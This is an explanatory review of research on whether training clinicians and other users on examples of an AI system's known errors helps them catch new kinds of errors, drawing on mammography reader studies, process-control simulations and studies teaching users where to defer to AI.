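# Whether training on known AI failure cases transfers to novel failure types

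## Error-exposure training and what counts as a new failure type

Error-exposure training prepares people to work with an AI system by showing them examples of its mistakes, identified as mistakes, before or while they use it. In medicine, the trainees are mostly clinicians who use AI to help read scans or make diagnoses, and who remain responsible for the final decision. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2023) cites figures implying that AI systems miss about 13 of every 100 abnormal chest X-rays and wrongly flag about 11 of every 100 normal ones.

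A set of training cases can include only some of a system's errors. Others appear later, when a clinic takes on different patients, replaces its scanners or updates its software. Whether people who have studied one set of errors also catch other kinds is a question of transfer, meaning the effect of training on cases it did not include. Few experiments have tested this with clinicians. Most of the direct evidence comes from aviation, online studies and simulated process control, in which volunteers run a model plant with an automated aid. This evidence applies only partly to a hospital reading room.

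### A session in a breast-screening unit

Suppose a radiologist is about to start reading screening mammograms with AI. In the training session, she opens an old case whose outcome the hospital knows from a biopsy or years of follow-up. The software has outlined one region as suspicious. She studies the images and decides whether she would call the woman back for more tests. After she enters her decision, the screen shows that the outlined region was normal tissue and that there was a small cancer in the other breast, where the software had marked nothing. She looks at both places again and opens the next case. After a few dozen cases, she has seen many that she knows the software got right and several that she knows it got wrong.

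Real training sessions come close to this. The reader study in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included 22 mammogram readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), only one of whom had used AI before. They watched a ten-minute video about the AI tool, then went through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer and, if so, where. The vendor supplied the session to mimic what would happen in a clinic.

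Committing to an answer first matters because a reader who sees the truth straight away never finds out whether the wrong mark would have swayed her. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane wants radiologists to follow the same order in daily work, forming a reading before they open the AI output.

### Why radiologists are asking for it

The case for such training starts from evidence that wrong AI output can make good readers worse. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) tested ten NHS breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial tool that outlined suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen a set with many AI errors. The tool missed a cancer in 14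 cases (false negatives) and marked a healthy breast in another 14 (false positives). It was right about the remaining 26 cancers and 6 normal cases.

On cancers that the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second, 0.44 compared with 0.47. But on healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly flagged, specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm without AI but only two did with it, although the tool displayed three prompts. The highest suspicion score among those prompts was 35 out of 100, and perhaps a low score reassured readers about a spot that had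 worried them.

These numbers need care because nearly half the AI outputs in the set were wrong, far more than a screening unit would see, and the unaided round always came first. Readers may have recalled fewer women in the second round whatever the tool displayed, which would also lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, as Taib and colleagues found. The eye-tracking counts against this explanation, since gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, according to the researchers' comments in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But the changes in gaze were small. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the study as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, which seems right.

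Taib and colleagues did not test any training, but others have called for it in commentary on the study and in similar work. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing residents. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane's group in Milan in which six breast radiologists followed deliberately falsified AI advice about a third of the time. The group recommends structured training on common AI failures and teaching based on cases where humans and AI disagree. Outside radiology, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations.

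Older research gives grounds for doubt. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the standard review of the subject, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too heavily on automated advice. Sánchez describes a recent trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model impaired the reasoning of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial is weak support for that conclusion, because it had no untrained group for comparison and because a general course about AI differs from practice on a particular system's mistakes.

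### Errors of omission and commission

The cancers that readers missed in the mammography study are omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the AI did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows wrong AI advice. Sánchez gives an example from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

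Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily, is behind both errors. Complacency means checking the system less than its actual reliability warrants. The two often occur together, but a complacent user makes no error as long as the software is right, which is one reason complacency can last. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and judged that simple practice does not overcome it.

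Training should produce appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) divides this into avoiding over-reliance and avoiding under-reliance, and cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which under-reliance, or ignoring good advice, was the more common and more harmful failure. Evaluating a training course only by the errors its graduates catch would overlook that harm.

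### A scale of novelty

A failure type is a group of AI errors that share a cause or a recognizable pattern. Suppose readers have trained on chest X-rays in which the software mistook a nipple shadow for a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be cancer. Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025), in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, found this error in the output of a commercial tool. The least novel failure these readers can meet afterwards is a new case of the same type, in which the software mistakes another patient's nipple shadow for a nodule.

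The same tool made a similar type of error when it mistook the edge of a shoulder blade, or blood vessels pointing straight at the viewer, for a nodule. The cause is much the same as with nipples, normal anatomy lying over the lung, but the shape and the place on the film are different. Readers who catch these errors because of what they learned about nipples show near transfer.

When a new failure type is unlike the taught ones, the taught cases give no hint of it. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) ran 300 radiographs from mock examinations through a commercial tool whose developer had trained it to detect seven abnormalities, including fractures and lung nodules. The tool missed a case of Paget's disease, a disorder that enlarges and deforms bone and was not one of the seven. Of the 26 radiologists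 who took the same examinations, 96% recognized it. This error is a miss rather than a false alarm, in bone rather than lung, and was caused by a gap in the tool's training. Catching it because of training on false nodules would be far transfer.

Some failure types cannot be taught in advance because they appear only once the patients, the data or the model change. For example, no collection of adult cases can include errors specific to young children. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested a tool built for adults on the chest X-rays of 958 children. Young children have a large thymus, a gland in the upper chest that shrinks with age, and they suspect the software can mistake its normal shadow for an enlarged heart or a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs. The tool reported a widened mediastinum correctly in 6 children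 and falsely in 71. Overall, it correctly cleared 90.3% of healthy chests at ages 7 to 14 but only 74% at ages 2 to 6. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, heart-size classifiers trained on four different adult datasets all gave more false alarms the younger the child was, below the age of 11.

Changes in data can have the same effect when the patients stay the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites, where the data differed from the data the system was built on (a distribution shift) and the system's decision thresholds needed resetting. The model itself can also change, and Clauser warns in Hall's report that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance may overlook a change after a software update.

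Some errors are hard to place on this scale. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues also show an underexposed film on which the software reported fluid around the lung in a healthy patient. This error could be classed as similar to the nipple shadow, since both are false alarms on normal chests, or as unlike it, since one came from poor exposure and the other from overlapping anatomy. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review AI failures as they review deaths and complications, recording each error's trigger separately from its mechanism and revising the categories as new failures come in. Two errors could then share a trigger but not a mechanism, or the reverse. A researcher who uses broad categories will count fewer cases of far transfer than one who uses narrow categories, even with identical data.

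The newest error is also not always the least like earlier ones. Mistaking a thymus for an enlarged heart is like mistaking a nipple for a nodule, because both errors treat normal anatomy as an abnormality. An error involving Paget's disease has less in common with either. A reader who had learned a broad enough lesson about normal anatomy might catch the thymus error the first time it appeared, even though no trainer could have shown it to her.

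### What the trainee takes away

Whether training transfers depends largely on what people learn from seeing an AI system fail. They might learn a pattern, such as "it marks nipples as nodules". *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines lessons of this kind for users of language models. Learning a pattern should help people with new cases of the taught type and with similar types, to the extent that they understand the pattern broadly enough. It should not help with dissimilar types, and it could even do harm if a reader relaxes because none of the known warning signs are present. The pattern also goes out of date when the software changes.

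The radiologist in the training session may instead learn a habit of searching the whole image herself before she looks at the software's marks, even if she learns nothing about the software's weaknesses. This habit does not depend on why the software failed, so it should work for errors of every type, including those that did not exist when she trained. It is limited by her own eyesight and knowledge. In the mammography study, readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed, so a full independent search could in principle recover most of what they lost with AI. The same readers working alone cleared only 21% of the healthy breasts that the tool wrongly marked, and a more independent reading would have gained them nothing in those cases. It is also uncertain how general such a habit becomes. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process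 Control*, people who had encountered missed alarms in training became more careful about the alarms but not about the aid's diagnoses.

Alternatively, the trainee may come to think less of the system. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that an automated aid's failures influence its users more than its successes do, and in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* radiographers' and students' trust fell during one session with a poor model. People who think less of the system should reject more wrong advice of every type, taught or not, but also more correct advice. Their lower opinion should help less with omissions than with commissions. A sceptical reader can easily dismiss a false mark, but when the software has failed to mark a cancer, her scepticism helps only if it makes her search harder.

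These outcomes can look alike. If trained readers override more wrong advice of an unfamiliar type, they may be checking better or just overriding more of everything. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, has a separate measure for each possibility. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong advice from right (a different quantity from a screening reader's sensitivity to cancer), and the criterion is how readily that person calls advice wrong. A learned pattern should raise sensitivity for the taught type and similar types, while a habit of checking should raise it more widely. A lower opinion of the AI changes only the criterion. To distinguish these outcomes, an experimenter has to test people on failure types they never saw in training, mixed with plenty of cases where the AI is right.

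## Does experience of one failure type improve checking for another?

In the experiment closest to such a test, Bahner and colleagues asked 24 engineering students in Berlin to supervise AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft cabin's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set ranges until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. The operator then has to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute the repair takes.

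When a fault occurs, an automated aid raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis and a list of steps to take. The operator can check the aid against the raw readings, which include tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a later version of the simulation in which two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. Because participants had to click to see each reading, the researchers could log what each participant checked and when.

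Catching a missed alarm and catching a wrong diagnosis take different kinds of checking. The operator has to sample readings while everything seems quiet to find a fault the aid has missed, whereas she has to look up the relevant readings after the alarm and before ordering the repair to find a wrong diagnosis. Both kinds of checking compete for her attention with two side tasks, writing down a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol that appears at unpredictable moments.

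On the first day, all the students practised finding and managing faults without the aid. On the second, they practised with the aid on ten faults. For half the students (the exposed group), the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done, so that nobody could overlook the aid's misses. For the other half (the warning-only group), the aid caught all ten faults. Its diagnoses were correct throughout the training in both groups. Both groups heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, so the experiment compares students who had experienced failures with students who had only heard that failures were possible.

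The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly. It missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. Neither group had seen it give a wrong diagnosis before.

### What the missed alarms changed

When the aid missed fault 10, 80% of the warning-only group (apparently eight of ten people) failed to notice before the cabin reached an extreme state, compared with 18.2% of the exposed group (apparently two of eleven). The exposed group had also checked more often beforehand. In the quiet minutes before the first nine faults, its members requested 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 in the warning-only group.

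The gap had nearly closed by the second missed alarm, when 22.2% of the warning-only group and 18.2% of the exposed group overlooked the fault. The warning-only group seems to have learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the exposed group had learned from training. The training was still useful, because in a breast-screening unit the first miss leaves a real patient's cancer undetected, and the readers may not learn of it for years.

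Experiencing missed alarms did not make participants check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Once the aid had raised an alarm, participants looked up an average of about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and Bahner and colleagues found no difference between the groups. At fault 14, 74% of all participants ordered the repair that the wrong diagnosis called for, with almost equal shares in each group. Those who rejected the diagnosis had checked more thoroughly on the first nine faults, looking up 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who accepted it.

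Bahner and colleagues concluded that a failure makes people more careful only about the function that failed. The exposed students looked at more readings before any fault had occurred, so they had evidently acquired something like a general habit of searching. But they applied it only while the aid was silent.

### How much 23 people can show

One student ignored the prescribed procedure, which left 23 for the analysis. The comparison at fault 14 is the weakest part of the analysis. By then the warning-only group had experienced two missed alarms during the test, and the exposed group had experienced four in all. If missed alarms make people warier of diagnoses, both groups would already have been warier, and the comparison could easily fail to show the effect. The checking scores on faults 1 to 9 are cleaner evidence, because only the exposed group had seen the aid fail at that point.

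Even those scores can only rule out a large difference. With groups of 11 and 12 people, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a training study. It would miss an effect of half a standard deviation about four times in five. The finding that the exposed group monitored more closely in quiet periods was barely significant, with a test statistic of 4.37 against a conventional threshold of about 4.32. Bahner and colleagues tested the two kinds of checking separately, so the effects may be similar in size even though one result just passed the threshold and the other did not. The evidence for a gap in omission errors at fault 10 is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

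About a fifth of the participants who made a commission error by accepting the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. A trainee could therefore carry a checking habit over to a new failure type and still make this kind of error.

Reichenbach and colleagues later looked into how this happens. They stopped the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked them what they had looked at and what it had shown. Of the eleven who had accepted it, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened them all. Four of those five seem to have looked without taking in what was on the screen, which Reichenbach and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. That leaves at most one who saw the contradiction and sided with the aid anyway. The sample is tiny, but counting clicks seems to overstate how much people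 check, and training people to open more readings would probably not have helped those four.

### Training on wrong diagnoses instead

Two years before the missed-alarm experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper tried the opposite training, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. According to a summary by Bahner and colleagues, participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses later cross-checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard a warning, but they monitored the system no more closely in quiet periods.

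The finding about quiet periods came from an exploratory analysis, and Bahner and colleagues do not regard it as clear-cut. Still, it makes the 2008 result more believable. The 2008 experiment alone leaves open the possibility that the verification score was a poor measure, or that diagnosis checking is too fixed a habit for any training to change. The 2006 experiment counts against both explanations because training did change diagnosis checking there. Each kind of checking improved after failures of its own function but, as far as these small samples can show, not after failures of the other.

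A 2008 journal article by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey also found that training with wrong diagnoses reduced complacency. It shares its task, type of training and three authors with the 2006 publication, so the two may describe a single experiment and should not count as two confirmations. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in the journal study followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with roughly three-quarters in the missed-alarm experiment. This gap can't be confidently credited to the matching training, because the 21% covers all participants, including those who had met no failures in training, and other differences between the experiments could also explain it.

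Reichenbach and colleagues provide better evidence that matching experience helps. They tested 88 students, half of whom received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them received one at the end, after the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in a row. Two of the 44 students with the early experience followed the final diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 without it (20.4%). In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure kept checking more of the relevant readings than the others (97.4% against 92.0%), even while their trust in the aid was recovering. Overall, far fewer people followed the wrong diagnosis than in the missed-alarm experiment. Students had to pass a skills test to take part, and the aid carried out the repair steps for them, which probably left more time for checking.

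A later experiment compared both kinds of training. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control task. The automatic system was fully reliable for some, detected faults but diagnosed them wrongly for others, and failed to detect faults for the rest. A week later, everyone spent three hours with a system that made both kinds of error. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained on missed faults met a wrong diagnosis. This fits the Berlin pattern and extends it to a one-week delay, which is closer to working life.

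This result also raises the possibility that training on one failure type makes people worse at catching another. Someone who has learned that a system overlooks faults, but is right whenever it reports one, might accept its reports more readily than someone with no training. The experiment does not settle this. Wrong diagnoses led to many more errors overall than missed faults did, so part of the high figure may only reflect how hard a wrong diagnosis is to catch. The groups also left training with different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the test. No one appears to have repeated the comparison with clinicians.

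### When distrust does spread

An older finding seems to contradict this. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray describe experiments with a simulated milk pasteurization plant. When participants came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component or in other systems. In AutoCAMS, one aid provides both the alarm and the diagnosis, so if the same pattern held, missed alarms should have made the students doubt the diagnoses.

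Muir and Moray asked people how much they trusted the machine, while the Berlin group counted what people checked. A participant might report less trust without changing their behavior. This difference probably explains only part of the conflict, because Muir and Moray also found that people used the automation less and monitored it more when they trusted it less.

The way the functions were connected may matter more. In the pasteurizer, one function was the control of a pump, which was supposed to deliver the flow the operator had asked for, and the other was the pump's display, which was supposed to show the true flow. The operator judges the control largely by reading the display, so an erratic display makes the control look erratic too, and a sensible person who cannot tell which is at fault will trust both less. In AutoCAMS the two functions are easy to separate, since a failure to raise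 an alarm is not obviously evidence about the quality of a diagnosis.

Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteurizer and ran the task with two groups of 12 students. The main analyses included nine students from the first group and ten from the second. In the first group, nine of the original twelve noticed that something was wrong but could not work out how the control errors differed from the display errors. An erratic display lowered the group's overall trust in the pump from about 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, but neither kind of error reliably changed the group's separate ratings of the control and the display.

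In Lee's second group, all engineering students, distrust did spread to some extent between the display and the control. An erratic display lowered trust in the pump's control from about 81 to 69. The evidence that control errors lowered trust in the display was much weaker. A constant control error reduced trust in the display from about 71 to 64, but in Lee's own Bayesian analysis the data were about three times as likely if control errors had no effect, and an erratic control error did not reduce trust in the display at all. Distrust therefore spread mainly from the display to the control, as one would expect if people judged the control through the display.

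FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 article by Lee and others on the same task as a failed replication of Muir and Moray. That label is only weak evidence about the spread of distrust, because several of the clearest differences from the original study in Lee's thesis concern other matters, such as whether people's early trust in a machine depends on faith in its future performance or on feeling that they can rely on it now.

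Research on simple warning systems has found a split much like the Berlin one. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding to a system's warnings, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when it gives no warning. Several studies suggest that missed alarms and false alarms affect the two differently. But Bahner and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether compliance and reliance are independent, so a complete separation may be too much to expect with more complicated aids as well.

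### Why specific trust is useful and still blocks transfer

Trust that varies from one function to another is good in itself. Suppose that an aid misses one fault in five but always diagnoses correctly. An operator who watches the readings when no alarm sounds and accepts the diagnoses is putting her effort where it can catch errors. If two missed alarms had made her doubt everything, she would also waste time checking the diagnoses and would sometimes reject a correct one. Bahner and colleagues accordingly treat their students' ability to distinguish between the two functions as desirable and as a precondition for appropriate trust.

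A trainee cannot tell a reliable function from an unreliable one that has not failed yet. In training, the exposed group saw the aid give eight diagnoses, all of them correct. An aid that was wrong 30% of the time would still get eight in a row right about 6% of the time. By fault 14 the run had grown to 19, and an aid that was wrong 10% of the time would get that many in a row right about one time in seven. The students had reasonable grounds for thinking the diagnoses were more reliable than the alarms, but much weaker grounds for leaving 40% of the relevant readings unopened, especially after a warning that the aid could fail.

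Training on missed alarms would protect people from wrong diagnoses only if it made them suspicious of diagnoses that had so far always been right. It might do so if they understood why the alarms had failed. For example, if a bad sensor feeds both the alarm and the diagnosis, an operator who knows about the sensor can treat a missed alarm as a reason to doubt the next diagnosis, even without ever having seen a wrong one. The Berlin experiments tested what people learn from the failures themselves, not the effect of explaining why the failures happened.

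*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey, who co-wrote that review, also worked on the Berlin experiments, in which training did have an effect. The conclusion holds if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of Reichenbach's 44 forewarned participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. It also seems right about instructions, because every student in the missed-alarm experiment had heard a warning, and most of those who had only the warning to go on overlooked the first miss. A claim that training has no effect would be too pessimistic, at least for failures of a function that people have already seen fail. The Berlin data do not contradict that claim for failures of other functions.

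It is unclear how much of this applies to radiologists. A mammography tool's marks correspond roughly to the alarm, and the score or category it attaches to a mark corresponds to the diagnosis. If the Berlin pattern holds, a radiologist who has trained on cancers that the software left unmarked will search unmarked tissue more carefully, but will be no more likely to question the category of a marked lesion. But the students were novices with a few hours of practice, and they had to click to uncover each reading. A radiologist has years of experience and sees the whole image at once, so a wrong category might seem odd to her even if she hadn't decided to check it.

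However, experience and a visible image are not enough on their own. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, a supposed AI product first gave a run of correct suggestions, and its later wrong ones misled even very experienced radiologists. None of the radiologists had trained on the product's failures, so the experiment cannot show whether such training would have carried over from one kind of error to another.

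Bahner and colleagues advise that training should cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail. For the aid in AutoCAMS, that means adding wrong diagnoses to the missed alarms. Clinical software can fail in many more ways. A chest X-ray tool that looks for seven abnormalities can miss each one, report it when it is absent or mark it in the wrong place, which makes 21 kinds of failure, not counting differences in cause. Trainers can also include only failures that someone has already discovered.

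## How much of a system's error a taught list of failures can cover

To teach people about an AI system's failures, trainers first need a list of them. Computer scientists have developed a procedure for making one, mostly for users of chatbots and image-recognition software. Trainers run the system on cases with known answers, collect the errors, sort them into groups and describe each group in words. They then teach users the descriptions and test whether the users rely on the system more sensibly. This training can protect users only from errors in the listed groups, unless what they learn carries over to other errors.

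### Building the list

Users seldom report errors, so trainers can't rely on complaints to find them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 exchanges between people and chatbots and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. A hospital that built its list from staff complaints would probably miss many errors too, so the procedure starts from a test set with known answers.

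*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete version of the remaining steps. Its software represents each image or question as a point in a space where similar items lie close together. It then searches for compact regions where people would do better if they ignored the AI or trusted it more. Each region must hold a minimum share of the data, and the same decision must be right for most of its cases. The software adds regions one at a time, always choosing the one that would most improve on what untrained people do.

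A language model then reads 15 examples from inside each region and 5 from outside, and writes a sentence meant to separate them. The software finds the outside example that fits the sentence best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the language model rewrites the sentence to exclude the first and include the second. One region held night-time pictures of highways with no cars. The first description didn't mention that the road was empty, because the captions listed only what was present, and it took two rounds of correction to add this.

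Each lesson covers one region. The trainee works through a case with the AI's answer on the screen and learns whether she and the AI were right, much as the NHS mammogram readers did in their vendor's session. She then also sees a description of the region, the advice for it, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

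The procedure assumes that a trained user follows the lesson when a new case falls inside a taught region, and otherwise does what she would have done without training. If so, training has no effect on untaught failure types. Mozannar and colleagues adopted this as a model of the learner, not as a finding about people, and based it on research which suggests that people decide by recalling similar past cases.

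### Choosing which failures to teach

An earlier paper, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), makes the same assumption. It proves that finding the shortest list that brings a user's errors down to a given level is at least as hard as the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest of many overlapping sets that together include everything. No known method solves every set-cover problem efficiently.

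A simple method comes reasonably close. It picks the lesson that would remove the most error, then the lesson that would remove the most of what is left, and so on. Write L(∅) for the error of an untrained user, L(D\*) for the error after the best possible list of a given length, and L(D) for the error after the simple method's list of the same length. Then

L(D) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(D\*) + (1/e) × L(∅)

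where 1/e is about 0.37. In other words, the simple list achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best list could.

The proof requires that every case in a region call for the same decision. It also relies on diminishing returns, because the more lessons a user has had, the fewer uncovered errors remain for the next one. In a simulation with small photographs of ten kinds of object, four lessons raised an idealized learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, and ten more added only 0.2 points. An extra lesson can't do harm in the proof because the learner never applies a lesson outside its region, but real learners do.

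### Learning the rules and failing to use them

In the 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question over to an AI. The researchers first looked for failure patterns in a real question-answering model. Its answers exactly matched the reference answers only about 69% of the time, but its performance hardly varied with the topic or length of the passage. One cluster of questions had clearly worse answers, but the researchers could see no theme in it. The model was also worse at "why" questions, but those were rare.

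They therefore built a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. A few words could list all of its failures, which is not true of any real system, so the experiment shows what training achieves under very favorable conditions.

Fifty people went through nine lessons, each on a different topic, and after each lesson they wrote a rule in their own words. A correct rule might be that the AI is bad at questions about plants. Only 25 of the 50 wrote correct rules. The others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant, or that were about the question's wording instead of its topic. With a competing method of choosing the examples, 14 of 50 wrote correct rules.

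On the test, people with correct rules scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the right ones, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the trained group. Some of this gap may exist because careful people both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. The trained group as a whole scored 58.2, compared with 57.6 for an untrained group that had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers before deciding.

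Even people with correct rules used them badly. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so people who handed questions to it at random would have scored about 46.7% on those questions. People with correct rules scored 53.4% on the questions they handed over, although the rules were on their screen. Using the rules consistently would have brought that score close to 100% on the taught topics.

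The lessons left out two of the 11 topics, which allows a small test of transfer. On the questions they handed to the AI, trained people scored 51.4 for taught topics and 43.0 for untaught ones, while the untrained group scored about the same on both (57.8 and 56.7). The lower score on untaught topics is consistent with a lack of transfer, but its margin of error is 17 points either way. The study was also poorly suited to testing transfer, because Mozannar and colleagues chose at random which topics the AI would fail on. People could not use its failures on plants to predict how it would do on politics. In a real system, related failures often have a common cause, so a lesson about one may help people predict another.

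### A gain on road images and none on exam questions

The 2023 study used real AI systems. In its first task, people looked at blurred pictures taken from a car and decided whether they contained a traffic light. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI alone was right 79.0% of the time. People using the AI scored 77.2% without lessons and 82.6% after ten lessons. This 5.4-point gain remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

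It is less clear whether the list of failures produced this gain. Another group practised on example pictures with feedback but never saw a description, and reached 80.4%. With about 50 people in each group, chance could easily account for the difference between that and 82.6%. Some descriptions were also too vague to help. One, "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", fits almost any picture taken from a car. The trainees may have gained mainly from practice with feedback, and if so they may have learned something more general than a list, but Mozannar and colleagues did not test them on other kinds of failure.

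All the participants, with or without lessons, had also read a card of facts about the AI. According to the card, the AI was right on 86% of pictures with no traffic light but on only 62% of pictures with one to four. Nobody can apply this pattern directly, because a person who knows how many traffic lights there are has already done the task. It is useful only as a warning to be wary when the AI reports no traffic light. Radiologists would have the same difficulty with a lesson such as "the software misses small cancers", because they can recognize a case of this failure only once they have found the cancer. Omission errors are therefore harder to teach as patterns than false alarms, where the software's mark shows the radiologist what to check.

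The second task used multiple-choice exam questions from 14 subjects, with answers and short explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2022–23 model behind ChatGPT. People alone got 52.8% right and the AI alone got 72.9%. Together they got 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% after seven lessons. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the lack of gain partly to the large gap in accuracy between people and the AI. They also note that many of the AI's explanations expressed uncertainty, which would have warned untrained users too.

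The gap matters because a user who rightly distrusts an answer still has to find a better one, and these users were right only about half the time on their own. Radiologists are better placed to do this, since the readers in the mammography study, working without AI, found most of the cancers that the software missed. A good list of failures should therefore help radiologists more than it helps people answering exam questions outside their field.

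### Coverage and error ratio

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lessons had failed on the exam questions. One possibility was that the model's errors were too scattered for any short list to capture. To check this, they defined two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. Let W be the cases in a test set that the system gets wrong, C the cases it gets right, and G all the cases that show a certain pattern. With vertical bars for the number of cases in a set, and ∩ for the cases that two sets have in common,

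coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones, so a ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, or an error rate of one in three.

A useful pattern needs both high coverage and a high error ratio. Suppose a chest X-ray tool makes 100 errors on 1,000 films. Thirty films show a prominent nipple shadow, and the tool is wrong on 12 of them. This pattern covers 12% of the errors and has an error ratio of 12/18, or 0.67. The pattern "patient over 60" might include 600 films and 66 of the errors, so its coverage is 66%, but its error ratio is only 66/534, or 0.12. The tool is wrong on 11% of these films and on 10% of all films, so a warning about older patients would be almost no use to the reader.

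Stringham and colleagues applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills. They counted a skill as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. Five skills met this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one did for GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, and it covered 11.2%, so someone who learned the whole list for GPT-4o would have no specific warning for nearly nine in ten of its errors.

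The list covered all of a model's errors once, in the mathematics part of the exam questions, where GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio above the 0.5 cut-off in every subject. But such a list amounts to advice not to use the model for mathematics. In the health subjects, where the model did better, two subjects had error ratios above the cut-off, and they accounted for 36.7% of the errors.

Stringham and colleagues left out one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have distorted the analysis. Leaving it out lowers these coverage percentages, perhaps by a lot, since a skill that a model always gets wrong is the easiest failure to teach. Errors might also cluster around something other than skills, such as long problems or unusual wording, and a list based on those clusters could cover more errors.

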